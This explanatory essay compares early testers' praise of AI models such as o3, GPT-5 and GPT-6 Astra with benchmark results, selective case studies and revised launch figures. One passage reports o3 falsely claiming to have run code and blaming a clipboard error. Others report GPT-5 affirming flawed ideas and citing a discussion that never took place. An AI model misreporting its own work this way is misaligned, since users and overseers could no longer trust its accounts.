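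## What early testers reported, set beside measured results

Companies often quote early testers' impressions when they launch a model. The claim that o3 could generate and evaluate new hypotheses came from early testers. They seldom publish anything like a log, so their impressions are harder to check than an agent's paper, which a judge can compare with the agent's logs to find misstatements.

### The o3 claim

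When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it wrote in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) that early testers had emphasised the model's "ability to generate and critically evaluate novel hypotheses", particularly in biology, mathematics and engineering. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger claim at the launch event. Buntz (2025) reports in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors* that Brockman said top scientists were for the first time telling the company that its models produced "genuinely useful novel ideas". The written version Brockman posted, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, omits both "for the first time" and "genuinely".

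OpenAI did not say how many testers it had heard from, who they were, how long they had used o3, what they had asked it to do or how often it had failed. The evaluation group METR spent 15 days testing early versions of o3 and o4-mini. If OpenAI's testers had a similar amount of time, few could have finished a biology experiment before the launch, so they were probably judging untested proposals. In the Stanford execution study, judgements of untested proposals barely predicted how the finished projects would score.

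In the same paragraph of the launch post, OpenAI says external experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than its earlier model o1 on difficult real-world tasks. This is better evidence than the testers' praise because it comes with a comparison, but it supports a different claim. OpenAI singled out programming, business and "creative ideation" as o3's best areas in that evaluation, and only the last sounds like generating hypotheses. The 20% is also a relative reduction, and OpenAI didn't give either model's error rate, so major errors could have fallen from 50 to 40 in every 100 tasks, or from 5 to 4.

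OpenAI published much fuller results for some of o3's other abilities. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety report released with the models, the security company Pattern Labs reports that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Similar results for hypothesis generation would have been far more informative to scientists than the testers' praise.

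### o3's scores on similar tasks

Researchers have since tested o3 on parts of the claim. In HypoBench, it named nearly all the features that mattered but was only about half right about how they affected the outcome. It did worse at critical evaluation. It missed most of the known errors in SPOT's papers, never gave the lowest novelty score to an idea that reviewers had judged not new, and predicted experimental results slightly less accurately than human experts.

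The testers had named mathematics as one of o3's strengths, and the scores fit that report better, because o3 was much better at finding faulty equations and proofs than at finding other errors.

The testers could still be right. o3 did better on SPOT than the other models in the original test, so someone used to an older model may well have noticed an improvement. An expert can also quickly dismiss many bad criticisms and keep the one good one. But a reader who took "critically evaluate" literally would probably not expect the model to miss four out of five errors.

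OpenAI's PersonQA, which asks factual questions about people, suggests how a model can become more impressive but less reliable. o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and made up answers to 33%, while o1 answered 47% correctly and made up answers to 16%. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true and more false ones. Assuming the models declined the remaining questions, 64% of the answers o3 gave were correct, compared with 75% for o1. A tester who remembers the best answers would prefer o3, but one who has to check every answer might prefer o1. The same could happen with hypotheses, although PersonQA did not test them.

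### Forty success stories

A tester's report can show that a model did something once, but not how often the model would do it again, even if the company publishes many such reports.

Suppose scientists try 10,000 hypotheses from each of two models, and the company publishes the 40 best successes for each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tried | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 10% |
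| Successes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stories published | 40 | 40 |
| Average number of tries per success | 100 | 10 |

Someone who read both collections could not tell which model was better. The lake scientist can test only one hypothesis each summer, so a success would take an average of ten summers with model B and a hundred with model A.

A single success is even easier to find. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

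1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 500 testers each try once and the success rate is 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A company with that many testers could almost always say truthfully that someone had received a useful new idea. To work out the success rate, a reader would need to know the total number of attempts, including those that testers gave up on and forgot.

### The GPT-5 case studies

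Some later reports are much more informative. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) covers work with the model in fields from immunology to black holes. Seven of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI. The paper describes many of the prompts, links to some of the conversations and includes failures.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro on a recent paper about gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper's first version proved that no step lowers the function by more than the step before if the step size is at most 1/L, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. A later version raised this limit to 1.75/L, the highest possible. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for a better limit. It proved a limit of 1.5/L in under 18 minutes, using a different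 method from the later version's. Bubeck checked the proof and estimated that most experts would have needed a few days to find it.

Bubeck adds that this was the first paper he tried. A model that succeeded on 1% of such papers would have only a 1% chance of succeeding on the first, so the result suggests a higher success rate. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because Bubeck might not have written about a failure.

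The case closest to the o3 claim comes from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. Years earlier, Unutmaz's laboratory had found that a compound interfering with cells' use of sugar increased the number of inflammatory immune cells, but did not know why. GPT-5 Pro proposed a mechanism and further experiments. It also predicted that briefly adding the compound while making engineered immune cells would help those cells kill cancer, which the laboratory had already confirmed in unpublished work. As in the Penadés case, this is one match with an unpublished result, and there is no count of failed predictions.

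The mathematician Timothy Gowers was more reserved, reporting that he had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution to his research. He found GPT-5 good at finding references and solving small, well-defined problems. It also explained why some of his more precise ideas could not work. When he offered vaguer ideas, it tended to respond that they worked and filled in details that proved wrong when he examined them. Its ability to criticise an idea seems to have depended on how clearly he stated it, which a benchmark containing only precisely stated ideas would not reveal.

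In one example, GPT-5 took 22 seconds to prove that a certain set of functions had a property Gowers needed. He estimated that this saved him one to three hours. The proof was correct, but one of his research students then pointed out that his condition on the functions was far too strict. Only multiples of a single bell curve met it, so the result was not worth proving.

Experts can also mistake a result that is new to them for one that is new to their field. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It first gave several wrong arguments, one of which relied on an online discussion that never took place. It then gave an elegant, correct proof. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro the question in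 a new conversation, it found Alon's paper.

### How failures drop out of a story

One of the case studies has appeared in two versions. The physicist Alex Lupsasca had worked out hidden symmetries in an equation for waves around a rotating black hole, and wanted to see whether GPT-5 Pro could find them too. In the 2025 account, the model wrongly answered after five minutes that there were none. Lupsasca started a new conversation with a simpler version of the equation, for empty space, which the model solved. When he then gave it the original equation again, it found the right symmetries in 18 minutes.

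OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) retells the story for a wider audience. In this account, Lupsasca gives the model the equation "with minimal guidance" and gets the right answer 18 minutes later. It leaves out the wrong answer and the easier problem. A physicist who read only this account might try a hard equation once, get a wrong answer and give up, although the first account suggests trying an easier version.

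The 2026 report profiles two scientists, Lupsasca and the mathematician Ernest Ryu, who have both since joined OpenAI, and one company, RetroBioSciences, which is an OpenAI partner. Their enthusiasm may be why the scientists joined, so it is not a sign of dishonesty. But researchers who found the model useless would be unlikely to join OpenAI or appear in its report.

Ryu's account is still useful because it shows how much the human did. He picked an open problem in optimisation that others had attempted but seemed likely to have a short proof. He spent three evenings, from eight until midnight, correcting the model's mistakes and abandoning dead ends. The profile of RetroBioSciences comes closest to giving a success rate. For some targets, about half of the protein variants that an OpenAI model designed worked better than the natural protein. However, that model specialised in proteins,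 and the profile does not give the rate for the other targets.

OpenAI also counted 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users. People probably wouldn't send so many if the answers were useless, but the count does not show how many answers were right or how many contained a new idea.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, a report about GPT-5 changed quickly as people repeated it. Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

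Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

Bubeck and colleagues later published the full count. At the end of October, Bloom listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. The team had asked GPT-5 to search for a solution to every open problem, and it found ten complete solutions, a rate of about 1.5%. Most of the other problems probably have no published solution to find, so the remaining 98.5% is not a failure rate. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea to problem 848, which the team then solved with help from earlier suggestions on the site.

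The searches were themselves impressive. One solution was in a side remark in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. Another was in a paper that never mentioned Erdős or his problem.

Bloom could correct Weil within days because Weil's claim was about specific problems on a public list, but nobody could check Brockman's remark about top scientists in the same way.

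About three months later, Weil's claim was also nearly true of a newer model. By January 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2, with help from proof-checking software, contributed to proofs of three open Erdős problems and the disproof of a fourth. The mathematician Terence Tao validated the solutions.

### Proofs that can be checked one by one

Selective reporting does less harm in mathematics, because a correct proof settles a question no matter how many attempts failed. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of its next major model, that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems, and larger results soon followed.

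In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). They also found that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. Guruswami and Gopalan ran into the same problem on a much smaller scale.

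In December, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, and Claude constructed an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports that computer checkers accepted a formal version of the proof.

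These results prove that AI can settle major open questions, but measuring how often it does so requires a separate test. In OpenProblemBench, model judges accepted 14% of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to unsolved problems. In both famous cases, people had already stated the question. No program can check whether a new biological hypothesis is true, so a list of a model's best biological hypotheses is hard to interpret until someone has tested them.

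### What users notice before benchmarks do

Early users' reports have the advantage of arriving before benchmark results. FrontierScience and SDE appeared only after OpenAI had released GPT-5, and OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT. Users' accounts may also be the only record of what a model could do on many tasks that no benchmark covers, such as explaining an old result from an immunology laboratory.

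Soon after o3's release, Mowshowitz collected users' complaints that it invented things and then defended them. One user found it brilliant 75% of the time and said it was lying the other 25%. The complaints are consistent with the rise in made-up answers on PersonQA, but OpenAI published that result at launch, so some users may have known about it.

The research group Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations with an early version of o3 that could not run code. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one conversation, it gave a number divisible by 3 as a prime, then blamed a clipboard error when the user objected. Some of the conversations came from AI agents built to look for odd behaviour, so the count does not show how often ordinary users would have seen such claims. The false claims still raise doubt about o3's judgement of its own work, which a scientist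 would need to trust before relying on it to evaluate hypotheses.

Users' impressions and benchmark scores diverged more for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a combined index from Epoch AI, but most of the people whose reactions Mowshowitz collected disliked it. Every, a company with a team of 30, reported that nobody there loved the model and that nobody who tried it switched back to it. They found that it wrote badly and stopped too early on long coding tasks.

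People working on hard mathematics were much happier. One had spent two months on a project with Claude Opus 5.5 and said that Astra finished it. Mowshowitz's explanation is that Astra solves very hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants. Benchmarks would tend to miss this weakness because their questions usually state exactly what to do. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on comments from people who chose to post them. A firmer comparison would have the same users rate a model and then score its work on the same tasks.

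### Scores that companies publish themselves

Measured results can also mislead when a company has a stake in them. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and apparently told its creator, Epoch AI, to keep the funding secret until the day of the demonstration. When Epoch published results for the released models in April 2025, o3 scored slightly lower than the smaller o3-mini, and o4-mini scored almost twice as high as o3.

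In September 2026, OpenAI revised several figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra within hours of publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The table shows some of the changes.

| Figure | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, made-up answers | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
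| GPT-5.6 Sol, made-up answers | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. Other changes helped Anthropic, whose models gained between one and two points on a medical test. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model and how it is run. That could explain many of the changes, but it would not easily explain a swing of nearly ten points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford noted that OpenAI had not said how many questions its test for made-up answers contained.

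The software around a model can affect its score more than any of these revisions. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which preserves more of the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was measured with the standard software. Astra's score with that same software, 62.7%, was still far above Sol's.

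Forlini could find the revisions because OpenAI had published exact numbers and web archives had saved them. The launch announcement also quoted an early tester, as o3's had 17 months earlier. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Niko Grupen of the legal software company Harvey said that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", a remark that contains no number to check.
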